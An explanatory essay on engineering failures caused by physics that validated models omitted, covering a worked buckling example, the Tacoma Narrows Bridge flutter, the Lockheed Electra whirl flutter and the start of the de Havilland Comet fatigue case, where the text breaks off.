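# Engineering failures traced to physics that validated models left out

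## How a model can pass its tests and still leave out a cause of failure

A mechanistic model predicts how a system will behave from stated physical or causal relations, usually with few adjustable quantities. For example, Newton's second law and a spring's stiffness are enough to predict how a given weight will bob on the spring. Engineers design bridges, aircraft and power grids with larger models of this kind, and banks have priced loans and securities with models of similar form. Some of these models passed careful tests but did not predict a failure in use, because its cause had no term in the equations. Such a cause is an omitted mechanism. Examples are the wind that twisted a suspension bridge apart, the repeated pressurisation that cracked the cabins of an early jet airliner, and the bit flips in memory chips used by software that computer scientists had proved correct. Some AI researchers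 now want to check an AI system's actions against a mathematical description of its surroundings, called a world model, which can have the same kind of gap.

Engineers calibrate, verify and validate a model before relying on it. Calibration means choosing the model's parameters (adjustable quantities, such as the stiffness of the spring) so that the model fits measurements. Verification means checking that a calculation, program or proof is correct with respect to the stated model. Validation means checking the model's predictions against measurements of the real system. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) borrows a rule of thumb from the fluid-dynamics specialist Patrick Roache that verification is solving the equations right, and validation is solving the right equations. A program can therefore pass verification even if its equations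 are wrong for the real system.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines validation as the process of assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, with the tolerance set by the model's intended use. The range of conditions in which evidence supports a model is its domain of validity, and people often want predictions from outside it. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Greenland glacier. Modellers calibrate on the speed of its surface in a steady state, validate on how fast its grounding line (where the ice lifts off the bed and floats) moved over the last decade, and then forecast how much ice it will lose by 2100. At each step the processes get more complicated and the supporting data get scarcer.

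### Why engineers trust models with few parameters

A model with one or two unknown parameters needs little data. Ten measurements are enough to determine a spring's stiffness, whereas deep neural networks need large datasets, as Jakeman and colleagues note. A model with few parameters is also harder to readjust after a poor test result, so a good fit to fresh data is stronger evidence for it. Groundwater modellers often split their measurements in two, tune the model on one part and test it on the other. According to *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), the model typically fits the second part poorly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again and the second part also becomes calibration data.

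An engineer can also read a small model line by line and question each assumption, which is an advantage over a neural network, whose internal relations are learned from data and may not be causal. But a reviewer can still miss a term that was left out, because its absence doesn't make any line look wrong.

The most important reason is extrapolation, because people build models for situations that nobody has measured. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) asks "what entitles us to make such predictions?" Part of the paper's answer is that a physical model usually combines a very reliable theory, such as conservation of momentum, with less reliable pieces called embedded models, such as a formula for how a material stretches. For example, a building may be taller than any before it while the steel in each beam stretches no more than steel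 has stretched in the laboratory. The embedded model is then used only within its tested range, and the reliable theory extends the result to the new building.

This argument depends on the quality of the theory and has little to do with how short the model is. Oreskes and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that simple accounts are more likely to be true than complex ones. The statistician Tony O'Hagan warns in his lecture slides that a mechanistic model, unlike a statistical one, does not in itself account for any of the uncertainty in its predictions. An engineer who runs a mechanistic model gets a number with no indication of whether the model left something out.

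### A steel rod under compression

The whole problem fits into one small example. The example is invented, and its figures are illustrative arithmetic from textbook formulas, not test results.

Suppose a straight, round steel rod 20 mm thick is squeezed from both ends, and the steel starts to deform permanently, or yields, at a stress of 250 megapascals (250 newtons per square millimetre). The simplest model of the rod's strength multiplies the yield stress by the cross-sectional area, 314 mm², which gives 78.5 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of eight tonnes. The yield stress is the model's only uncertain parameter. An engineer calibrates it on a few short rods and validates the model on new rods of every length up to 200 mm. Each rod gives way close to 78.5 kN, so the model passes.

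Long thin rods fail differently. Anyone who has pressed on the end of a plastic ruler has seen it bow sideways well before the plastic crushes. This is buckling, and Leonhard Euler worked out its mathematics in the eighteenth century. Suppose a rod under a load P has bowed sideways by a small distance y at some point. The load now acts off-centre there and bends the rod further with a moment P × y. The rod resists with a moment equal to EI times its curvature, where E is the stiffness of the material (200 gigapascals for steel) and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a round rod of diameter d, I is πd⁴/64, which comes to 7,854 mm⁴ here. If both ends can pivot, the smallest load at which the two moments balance in a bowed shape is

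P = π²EI / L²

where L is the rod's length. At that load the straight shape stops being stable. Neither E nor L appears in the model "strength = yield stress × area".

| Length of rod | Yield stress × area | Euler buckling load | Which one governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 78.5 kN | 1,550 kN | yielding |
| 200 mm | 78.5 kN | 388 kN | yielding |
| 444 mm | 78.5 kN | 78.5 kN | crossover |
| 1 m | 78.5 kN | 15.5 kN | buckling |
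| 2 m | 78.5 kN | 3.9 kN | buckling |

An ideal rod fails at its yield load or its buckling load, whichever is lower. At 200 mm, the length tested, the buckling load is five times the yield load, so the rods yield before they buckle. Beyond about 444 mm, the buckling load is lower. A 2 m rod buckles at about 3.9 kN, the weight of about 400 kg. The model leaves out buckling, so it predicts that the same rod will hold about eight tonnes, 20 times as much.

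Real rods near the crossover fail at lower loads than either formula predicts, because rods are never perfectly straight or loaded exactly along their axes. A 444 mm rod with a bow of 0.44 mm at its middle begins to yield at about 52 kN, a third below both values.

More tests on short rods do not correct the model's error for long ones. Suppose individual results scatter around 78.5 kN with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The engineer knows the average strength to within about 1.5 kN either way (a 95 per cent interval) after ten tests, and to within about 0.15 kN after a thousand. The interval narrows around 78.5 kN, but the strength of the 2 m rod is 3.9 kN. If the engineer applies the model to that rod, the extra tests only make the wrong answer look more precise.

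The strength of straight rods does not vary with length below 444 mm, so an engineer who plotted load against length for short rods alone would see a flat line and might well conclude that length is irrelevant.

### Parameter uncertainty and structural error

One source of uncertainty in the 78.5 kN prediction is the steel's yield stress. The steel might come from a batch that yields at 240 or 260 megapascals, so the rod's strength could be anywhere from 75.4 to 81.7 kN. This is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values of the quantities in a model. More measurements reduce it, and running the model thousands of times with different yield stresses shows how much it affects the prediction. Every run would predict a strength between 75 and 82 kN for both the long rod and the short one.

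Structural error is the error that remains at every parameter value because the model's form is wrong or incomplete. To make the model predict 3.9 kN for the 2 m rod, the engineer would have to set the yield stress to about 12 megapascals, and its predictions for short rods would then all be wrong by a factor of twenty. Jakeman and colleagues concede that structural error is hard to express as a range of parameter values, and that validation "can only partially assess it" because experiments rarely cover all conditions of use.

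In the rod, the omitted mechanism doesn't affect the calibrated parameter, and the yield stress really is 250 megapascals. Often, though, missing physics biases the parameters. O'Hagan gives an example in his slides *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016). A machine turns effort x into work y, and the model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the machine also loses work to friction, which the model omits, and the loss grows with effort. O'Hagan fitted the model to simulated measurements with efforts between 2 and 6. With 11 measurements the estimate of β was 0.533, with a standard error of 0.023. With 91 it was 0.528, with a standard error of 0.007. With unlimited data it would settle at 0.529, or at 0.565 if the efforts were between 0.1 and 4. "With more data we become more sure of these wrong values", he writes. In an earlier paper on the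 same machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) argue on theoretical grounds that this problem is typical of science-based models. One remedy is to add a discrepancy term to the model, which represents the gap between the calibrated model and reality.

Friction in O'Hagan's machine acts a little at every level of effort, so it leaves traces. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review of the field, lists two signs that a model's structure is wrong. The first is that the errors left after calibration form a smooth or correlated pattern when plotted against the test conditions. The second is that the predictions get worse under conditions that the calibration did not include. An analyst could find the first sign in the machine, although O'Hagan cautions that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature. By contrast, the errors on short rods are pure scatter, and the second sign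 appears only when somebody loads a long rod. Routine checks on residuals therefore catch mechanisms that are weakly present in the tests, but miss mechanisms that act only beyond a threshold.

### What a passed test supports

Oreskes and colleagues point out that concluding a model is right because its predictions match measurements is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, someone promises to stay at home if it rains, but a visitor who finds that person at home cannot infer that it is raining. The inference fails for the rods too. The rule "the rod fails at its yield load" and the rule "the rod fails at its yield load or its buckling load, whichever is lower" give identical predictions for every straight rod under 444 mm, so measurements on those rods cannot show which rule is right. Oreskes and colleagues call this non-uniqueness. They add that two mistakes inside a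 model can cancel each other, so that a faulty model fits the measurements without anyone knowing it is faulty.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible, and that such models can at best be partially confirmed. They use "verification" to mean a demonstration of truth, a much stronger standard than the engineering sense of checking a calculation against its stated model. They accept that the purely mathematical parts of a model, or an algorithm in a program, can be verified in that narrower sense. Their claim about validation is the contentious one. Rykiel (1996), surveying ecology, found that some authors considered validation essential and others impossible, and that authors also disagreed over whether models can ever be validated or only invalidated. Sornette and colleagues reply to Oreskes that the impossibility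 is "hardly news". Statisticians have taught for decades that a test can reject a hypothesis but cannot prove it, and people still have to decide whether to rely on a model.

Not much separates the two camps on the substance. Both hold that agreement with data supports a model by degrees, and that varied tests support it more than repeated ones. Sornette and colleagues go further and try to write down how much. After each test, trust in the model is multiplied by a factor F. One version is

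F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴

where tanh is a function that rises from zero and levels off at 1. The ratio p/q grades how well the model accounts for the new observation compared with the alternatives, with 10 for a good fit and 0.1 for a poor one. The number c grades the novelty of the test, from 1 for a marginally useful test to 100 for an important new one.

The rods can again illustrate the formula. If the first short-rod series counts as an important new test with a good fit, F is 2.9. Sornette and colleagues treat repeats as a larger sample within the same test, so further short-rod tests cannot raise F above 3. If one 2 m rod is then loaded and the result is graded as an important test with a poor fit, F for that test is about 0.0004. This one bad result outside the tested range more than cancels all the support from the short rods, which matches how engineers would react.

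The formula's weakness is c, because someone has to judge how novel a test is. Sornette and colleagues admit that this requires some prior understanding of the physics, which makes the number "possibly self-referencing". An engineer who has never heard of buckling would give a test of a 2 m rod a low novelty rating and probably would not run it. The formula therefore describes well how a surprising test changes trust in a model, but it gives little help in finding such a test.

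Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five follow-up studies of groundwater models, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. They write that such models typically fail because the modellers had the wrong conception of the system or because the system later changed in ways they had not anticipated. Five is a small number, and aquifers are harder to know than steel rods, but people had already compared these models with data and accepted them.

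Davis and co-workers, writing about nuclear waste repositories, argued against testing a model in areas with no bearing on the regulations, because it wastes money and can lead people to reject an adequate model needlessly. Their argument holds for a factory that will only ever use rods under 200 mm, where a test at 2 m would be pointless. But it depends on the designers already knowing which differences matter. Oreskes and colleagues answer that success in varied settings supports the ideas behind a model, and that failures there help to mark its limits. Their answer is stronger wherever the conditions of use are new.

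A domain of validity also covers more than length. The short-rod tests measured the load at which a rod gives way in one slow push at room temperature, so they don't support predictions about the same 200 mm rod after a million pushes or in a fire. Oliver and colleagues say that agreement with data alone only ensures that a model can predict the observed quantities under the observed conditions. They ask engineers to also check whether the prediction depends on anything the tests did not exercise, and whether each embedded model stays inside its own tested range.

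The last of these checks does not catch the rod's failure. When the 2 m rod buckles, the stress in the steel is only about 12 megapascals, a twentieth of what the short rods withstood, so the material is well inside the range of the tests. The geometry has changed, but the engineer who left length out of the model has no reason to look there. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that if the system contains a phenomenon nobody has recognised, and the validation measurements happen to be insensitive to it, their procedure cannot detect that anything is missing or that the validation was insufficient.

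They say a phenomenon missing from the model is most likely to appear in experiments on the actual system or something very close to it. Such tests are expensive, hard to instrument and few, while tests on single components are cheap, numerous and easy to control. The rod can be tested whole by loading one 2 m specimen, but the designer of a long bridge has no full-size specimen to test in a gale.

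## Wind-driven flutter: the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the Lockheed Electra

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet, then the third longest in the world. It fell on 7 November that year in a wind of about 42 mph. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had relied on a theory that is good at predicting how far a suspension bridge moves under a steady load but has no term for the effect of wind on a deck that is already moving.

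### The deflection theory

A suspension bridge hangs its deck from two main cables by vertical ropes called hangers. When a lorry stands on one part of the deck, that part sinks and another part rises. Nineteenth-century designers limited the movement with a deep latticed beam, or truss, along each side of the deck, and they calculated the forces in it as if the cables kept their shape. In the late 1880s the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published a more accurate method, which allowed for the cables sinking along with the deck. Engineers call it the deflection theory. In its simplest form, the bending moment left for the truss to carry at any point is

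M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

where M₀ is the moment that the load would cause in a deck without cables, H is the pull in the cables from the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull that the load adds, y is the sag of the cable at that point, and v is the distance the deck has sunk. The older method stops after the second term. The third term is the relief that comes from a taut cable resisting a change of shape, and it grows with H. The longer and heavier the bridge, the less work remains for the truss.

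Moisseiff applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909, and over the next thirty years he and his colleagues used it to design more slender decks. The Tacoma deck relied mainly on its cables to resist vertical bending. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the deck's stiffness and a tension of 58,300 kN in each cable. An illustrative calculation from those values shows that when the deck bends into one full wave along the span, the cables resist about 68 times as strongly as the deck's own stiffness does.

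In 1933 Moisseiff and Frederick Lienhard extended the theory to steady wind from the side. When wind pushes a deck sideways, the deck hangs at an angle, like a pendulum, and its weight pulls it back. They calculated that the cables could take up to half of the wind's force, so a deck could be narrow as well as shallow.

The evidence seemed to support the theory. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 nearly doubled the longest existing span, opened without any stiffening truss, and remained steady. The Golden Gate Bridge followed in 1937. In model tests that the University of California published in 1933, the theory gave the stress in the main cables without appreciable error and the bending moments in the truss to within about 10 per cent. But the George Washington Bridge is wide and very heavy, so wind barely moved it whether or not the theory was complete. Like the short rods that gave way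 at their yield load, it did not test the mechanism that the model left out.

State engineers under Clark Eldridge first designed the Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff proposed solid steel girders 8 feet deep, which cost much less, and his design won. Wind blows through an open truss but has to go over and under a solid girder.

| | Golden Gate | Tacoma Narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Main span | 4,200 ft | 2,800 ft |
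| Width between cables | 90 ft | 39 ft |
| Depth of truss or girder | 25 ft | 8 ft |
| Width to span | 1 : 47 | 1 : 72 |
| Depth to span | 1 : 168 | 1 : 350 |

T. L. Condron, an engineer who reviewed the plans in September 1938, objected that no large bridge had ever been so narrow for its length. He went to Berkeley to ask about the model tests, which could check only what the theory already calculated. R. E. Davis, the professor he consulted there, felt reasonably confident about the calculated deflections. Condron accepted them, citing Moisseiff's reputation, but still recommended a wider deck.

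Accounts of the bridge usually give about 120 mph as the steady wind it could withstand. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so the wind on the day of the collapse exerted about an eighth of the force of a 120 mph wind.

### The morning of 7 November 1940

The deck had moved in waves since its construction, which earned the bridge the name Galloping Gertie. The owners tried tie-down cables, which snapped, and hydraulic buffers, which failed because sandblasting had damaged their seals. Stays joining the cables to the deck at mid-span held but helped little. F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested models in a wind tunnel for the toll authority and finished his first studies on 2 November. He suggested drilling holes in the girders or fitting them with streamlined fairings. The authority preferred fairings, but the bridge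 collapsed on 7 November.

STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* describes how the bridge collapsed. Early in the morning, in a sustained wind of 38 mph, the deck rose and fell in waves 38 times a minute, with a total travel of about three feet. By 10 a.m. the wind had reached 42 mph. The motion then slowed to 12 cycles a minute, and the two halves of the span began to twist in opposite directions, tilting the roadway up to 45 degrees each way. Farquharson filmed it. Shortly after 11 a.m. the girders buckled, hangers broke one after another, and most of the main span fell into the water.

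### Air forces that feed the motion

A twisting deck behaves much like a weight on a spring. If θ is the angle of twist and a dash marks its rate of change, the motion in still air follows

θ″ + bθ′ + ω²θ = 0

where ω fixes the natural frequency and b is the damping, which stands for friction in the joints and other losses. The term bθ′ opposes the movement and drains its energy, so a twist dies away.

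Engineers can calculate ω with the deflection theory. Using the cable pull and the masses that Song and colleagues list, a hand calculation gives a frequency of about 0.19 Hz (cycles per second) for the one-wave twist, close to the 0.2 Hz that Farquharson timed. But the theory treats wind as a constant sideways push, which shifts the deck's resting position and does not affect whether a twist dies away.

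Real wind also exerts a moment that depends on how fast the deck is turning. When the deck tilts, the flow around it changes, and part of the resulting force acts in the direction of the motion. If that part is aθ′, where a depends on the wind speed, the equation becomes

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

MIT OpenCourseWare gives the solution as a wave whose height is proportional to e^(kt), with k = (a − b)/2. Below a critical wind speed, a is smaller than b and the twist fades. Above it, net damping is negative and even a tiny twist grows exponentially, which engineers call flutter. A steady wind supplies the energy, just as a steady bow drives a violin string.

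A small amount of negative damping is enough to build up a large oscillation. Engineers quote damping as a ratio, (b − a)/2ω, which is 1 per cent for a structure that loses about 6 per cent of its swing in each cycle. If, for illustration, the wind brings the ratio to −1 per cent, each swing is e^(0.02π) times the last, an increase of 6.5 per cent. The swing then doubles every 11 cycles, or every 55 seconds at 0.2 Hz. After ten minutes it has grown about 1,900-fold, so a twist of a fiftieth of a degree, too small for anyone on the bridge to notice, would reach almost 38 degrees if the growth rate held.

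The theory cannot produce this growth for any values of its parameters. Stronger steel, a different girder or a better estimate of the cable pull changes ω, but the wind's contribution to damping stays at zero. The error is structural in the sense used for the steel rods.

The physical source of the term took longer to settle. *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge* (Green and Unruh, 2006) builds on an account by the engineer Allan Larsen. As the tilting deck passes through level, a vortex (a swirl of low-pressure air) forms behind the windward girder, on the side that edge is moving towards. The vortex pulls the deck towards itself as it drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed. If it crosses in exactly one period of the twist, it does no net work on the deck. It removes energy from the twisting motion in a slower wind and adds energy in a faster one.

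The calculation is short. With T for the crossing time and P for the period of the twist, the vortex's turning force falls steadily from its full value at the windward edge, through zero in the middle, to the opposite value at the far edge. The deck's turning speed follows a cosine. Multiplying the two and adding up over the crossing gives

work ∝ (2/φ)(1 − cos φ) − sin φ, with φ = 2πT/P

which is zero at T = P and positive when T is shorter. For a deck 39 feet wide and a period of 5 seconds, the crossing takes one period at a wind of 31 feet a second, or 21 mph. At 42 mph it takes half a period. While the windward edge rises, the vortex above the deck sits on the windward half and lifts it. When that edge starts to fall and the leeward edge rises, the vortex has moved to the leeward half and lifts that. It therefore works with the motion all the way across.

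Larsen's model agrees with wind-tunnel measurements near the critical speed but not at high speeds, where it predicts that negative damping fades. In the tunnel, negative damping kept growing in proportion to the wind speed. Green and Unruh add a wider region of low pressure behind the vortex, which makes the model match the data. They acknowledge that they chose some of the model's four parameters from their own simulations, and that the simulated damping could be wrong by 30 to 50 per cent at some points. Their model also does not explain why the violent twisting began when it did.

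### Why resonance is the wrong explanation

Many physics textbooks explain the Tacoma Narrows collapse as resonance, in which an outside force pushes at the structure's natural frequency. The usual candidate for that force is the regular shedding of vortices from alternate sides of a blunt object. These vortices form even when the object is still, at a frequency that depends on the wind speed and the object's shape.

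Vortex shedding does not match the frequency of the bridge's twist. Green and Unruh put the shedding frequency at about 1 Hz in a 42 mph wind, five times that of the twist. The simulation by Song and colleagues gives about 0.8 Hz when converted to the bridge's size and wind. Resonance on that scale would also need very precise tuning. A structure with a damping ratio of 0.5 per cent, for example, responds strongly only to a push within about 1 per cent of its natural frequency, and wind does not stay that steady for an hour.

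Resonant motion peaks at one wind speed and shrinks on either side of it, but above their critical speed, the wind-tunnel models became less stable as the wind rose. Physics Today cites a 2003 article in which the physicist Bernard Feldman found no resonance in how the size of the twisting varied with wind speed.

Vortex shedding does help explain the waves earlier in the morning. Song and colleagues simulated the air and the moving structure together, on a grid of about 13 billion points, starting from a bridge at rest. The shedding frequency was close to that of a vertical wave with ten half-waves along the span, and the deck began to move up and down in that pattern, much as witnesses had reported. Twisting grew at the same time and eventually dominated. In the twisting phase, the vortices formed at the deck's own frequency because its motion was now producing them.

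Resonance, the popular explanation, is the right kind of mechanism for the motion that people had been crossing the bridge to enjoy, but it does not explain the twisting that destroyed the bridge. Designers guard against resonance by keeping the frequency of the driving force away from the structure's natural frequency, which would not have prevented the twisting.

### The slack-hanger theory

The mathematician Joseph McKenna and others argued that the wind was only part of the cause and that the instability came from the structure itself. Hangers can pull but not push, so if one side of the deck rises far enough, its hangers go slack and only gravity brings it down. The restoring force then stops growing with distance. In such a system, the same push can sustain either a small swing or a large one, depending on how the motion started, so a gust could switch the bridge from one to the other.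 The theory is attractive because witnesses described the change to twisting as almost instantaneous, with little change in the wind.

Green and Unruh raise two objections. Farquharson walked onto the bridge while it was twisting and reported that the hangers were not slack. The theory also assumes a regular outside force, with a frequency and strength chosen to produce the large swing, and doesn't explain why wind would supply one. Every suspension bridge has hangers that can slacken, so the theory would also have to explain why other suspension bridges are still standing.

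A later version by the mathematicians Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola needs no external periodic force. In their equations, which leave out the air, a vertical wave with enough energy spontaneously transfers it to twisting. Song and colleagues added wind to the same structural equations. The wave with ten half-waves must hold 82.1 megajoules before it turns into twisting without wind, but with wind the twisting grew rapidly once the vertical motion held about 0.85 megajoules, roughly a hundredth as much. The twisting stopped growing when they switched the wind off partway through, and it still grew when they kept the wind but prevented all vertical movement.

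These runs are strong evidence that the air drove the twisting, but the simulated air was far more viscous than real air, and the structural equations leave out friction, which makes it easier for any motion to grow. The simulated hangers also cannot go slack, so the runs do not test McKenna's original proposal. Farquharson's observation remains the best evidence against that proposal.

### The 1941 investigation and the forgotten bridges

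The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate: Othmar Ammann, who had designed the George Washington Bridge, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, and Glenn Woodruff. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), appeared within five months. According to the conclusions reprinted by STRUCTURE, the bridge was well designed and built to resist every static force that engineers usually considered. The investigators attributed the failure to excessive oscillations, which the bridge's extraordinary flexibility had made possible, and added that criteria for rigidity against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces.

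Green and Unruh credit the board with recognising negative damping, and the board's evidence supports them. At the California Institute of Technology, Louis Dunn mounted a model of a short section of the deck in a wind tunnel, let it twist freely and measured how the swing changed. Damping was positive in light wind, fell to zero at a critical speed and was negative above it. The board was more cautious in its conclusions, attributing the vertical waves to turbulence and saying only that twisting tends to increase once it starts in high wind.

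They also say the twisting probably started when the band fastening the mid-span stays to the north main cable slipped, which left that cable free to move unevenly. This would explain why the deck had gone hours without twisting in a wind well above the critical speed for twisting. But twisting also starts in the simulation by Song and colleagues, which has no band that could slip. Most likely, the wind could already drive the twisting and the stays had been holding it back, so a stronger band would only have delayed it.

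Farquharson's model tests had led the owners to their last plan, adding fairings to reduce the vertical waves they could see. The board found the evidence that fairings would have reduced these waves inconclusive, and saw signs that they would have made the twisting worse.

The dangerous motion was not new either. The Washington State transport department's history, *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, describes a "blind spot" among suspension-bridge designers of the 1930s, who blamed earlier collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Wind had damaged the Dryburgh Abbey bridge in Scotland in 1818 and wrecked the bridge at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854 and the Niagara-Clifton bridge in 1889. John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind. In a survey of such cases published four months after Tacoma fell, J. K. Finch of Columbia University wrote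 that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten". Sibly and Walker later placed Tacoma in a series of major bridge failures about thirty years apart.

More recent warnings came from the Thousand Islands, Deer Isle and Bronx-Whitestone bridges, which opened in 1938 or 1939 with shallow solid girders, moved in the wind and needed extra bracing. Engineers knew about these movements but considered them a nuisance to users, because their theory included no mechanism by which a harmless vibration could become dangerous.

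The Golden Gate Bridge, which had stood since 1937, supported the theory less strongly than it had seemed to. In the 1950s Farquharson and a colleague, Vincent, tested section models of several bridges. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, reports that the Golden Gate model, like Tacoma's, was strongly unstable in twisting. Scanlan judged the bridge's stability only marginally acceptable even after engineers added a horizontal truss beneath the deck around 1955.

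Adding the missing term was harder than recognising it. Friedrich Bleich, also of Columbia, tried in 1948 to borrow it from the theory of thin aircraft wings. Scanlan calls this a clear misapplication, since air separates from the sharp edges of a bridge deck and follows a wing smoothly. From the late 1960s Scanlan and his students measured the term instead. They wrote the air's turning moment on a section of deck as

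M = ½ρU²B²(b₁h′ + b₂α′ + b₃α)

where ρ is the density of air, U the wind speed, B the width of the deck, h its height and α its angle of twist. The coefficient b₂ does the work of a in the damping equation. Engineers find the coefficients by moving a model of the deck in a wind tunnel, and then use them to calculate the critical wind speed of the full bridge.

The method works well for small movements. Two groups predicted the response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, the longest suspension span when Scanlan wrote, to well within 10 per cent. But low-speed wind tunnel tests do not reproduce the ratio of inertia to viscosity in the real flow, and Scanlan called the usual argument that this hardly matters for sharp-edged decks "mostly unverified". Even so, he knew of no comparable collapse since 1940. Designers still use the deflection theory for the loads it was made for.

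### Whirl flutter in the Lockheed Electra

Aircraft engineers knew about flutter long before bridge engineers did. Wings and tails had fluttered on aircraft of the First World War, and by the mid-1930s there was a firm theory of flutter for thin wings. So when Lockheed designed the Electra, a four-engine turboprop airliner, it checked the aircraft for flutter by calculation and in flight tests at progressively higher speeds. Its engineers assumed that the engine mounts would keep their full stiffness.

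The Electra entered service in January 1959. On 29 September that year, a Braniff Airways Electra lost its left wing over Buffalo, Texas, and all 34 people on board died. On 17 March 1960, a Northwest Airlines Electra lost its right wing over southern Indiana, killing all 63 on board. Both aircraft were nearly new. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated American air accidents, eventually attributed both accidents to a motion called propeller whirl.

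A spinning propeller is a gyroscope. If a gust tips its shaft upwards, the shaft also swings sideways, and on a flexible mount the hub starts to trace a small circle. The air turns the propeller sideways too, because when the disc tilts up, the blades on the down-going side meet the air at a steeper angle and pull harder than those on the other side. This push acts at right angles to the tilt. If the hub circles in the opposite direction to the blades, the push points along the hub's path and adds energy to the motion, as the vortices did to the twisting of the bridge.

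For a mount that is equally stiff up-and-down and sideways, a textbook calculation gives a compact condition. The circling grows when

s > Cω, where ω = [√(G² + 4IK) − G] / 2I

Here s is the strength of the sideways push for a given tilt, which rises with airspeed, C is the damping, and ω is the rate of circling. I is the inertia of the engine and propeller about the mount, K is the stiffness of the mount, and G measures the gyroscopic effect. A softer mount slows the circling, so damping removes less energy for the same size of motion and a weaker push from the air is enough to overcome it.

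For example, if a propeller's gyroscopic effect satisfies G² = IK, halving the mount's stiffness K lowers the push that the mount can withstand to 59 per cent of its original value, and cutting K to a quarter lowers it to 34 per cent. An aircraft with a comfortable margin at full stiffness can therefore lose it well inside its normal range of speeds. Test flights of an intact aircraft would not reveal this, because the circling dies out at every speed the pilots try.

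The Electra's intact engine installation had a whirl frequency of about 5 Hz, above the frequencies of the wing's main motions. As a mount weakened, the whirl frequency fell towards about 3 Hz, where the wing bends and twists readily, and the whirling engine could then shake the wing until it broke. The Civil Aeronautics Board named oscillation of the outboard engines as the cause of the flutter in the Northwest accident, with reduced structural stiffness and severe turbulence as contributing factors. The Board had less success establishing what had weakened the mounts.

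E. S. Taylor and K. A. Browne had predicted the mechanism theoretically in 1938, in a paper on isolating aircraft from engine vibration. Piston-engined aircraft of the time had such wide margins against it that designers treated it as a curiosity, and it played no part in the Electra's clearance. By contrast, bridge designers at the time of Tacoma had no published calculation for the twisting of an H-shaped deck.

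Crash investigators suspected whirl flutter, and tests confirmed it. The Federal Aviation Agency limited the Electra's speed while Lockheed and government researchers worked on the problem. At the Langley Research Center in Virginia, NASA mounted a one-eighth-scale Electra model in a new wind tunnel. The model was stable with mounts of normal stiffness, but when the researchers softened the outboard mounts, the propellers went into whirl and the wing fluttered at speeds the real aircraft could reach. Lockheed then strengthened the mounts, engine housings and wings of the whole fleet, and no Electra was lost to whirl flutter again.

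The flaw in the Electra's flutter clearance lay in the assumed value of K, the stiffness of the engine mounts, but the usual study of parameter uncertainty would not have found it. The stiffness varies by a few per cent from one new aircraft to another, and the margin easily covered that. The clearance left out a process, damage in service, that could take K far outside this range, and an instability that mattered only at such values. American certification rules now require the maker of a large aircraft to show that it stays free of flutter after any single element of the structure supporting an engine has failed.

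## Metal fatigue in the de Havilland Comet

De Havilland, the British maker of the Comet, tested the airliner's cabin for metal fatigue, in which a load far too small to break a part at once cracks it after many repetitions. A section of cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure in the company's tests, but fatigue burst the cabins of two Comets in flight in 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 flights.

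The Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. To operate profitably, it needed a light structure and had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. At that height, the pressure inside the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside, about 50% more than the usual difference. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once.

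### The losses near Elba and Naples

On 10 January 1954, a Comet known as Yoke Peter was climbing away from Rome when a radio message from its crew broke off in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its owner, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), suspended Comet flights. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness rules, looked for possible causes. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955), the committee thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, but its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings. De Havilland's designers believed the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin.

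Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples at about the same point in its climb from Rome, killing all 21 on board, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Lord Cohen, a judge, led a public inquiry that autumn. Most of its technical evidence came from the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aeronautical research centre at Farnborough.

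### The designers' model of the cabin

The skin of a pressurised cabin is in tension, like the skin of a balloon. In a plain cylinder the stress around the circumference is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

The Comet's cabin had a radius of 61.5 inches, and its skin was 0.036 inches thick around the windows, so the hoop stress formula gives about 14,100 psi. Windows and hatches interrupt the skin and raise the stress near their corners. De Havilland calculated 28,000 psi there, less than half of the roughly 65,000 psi at which the alloy breaks.

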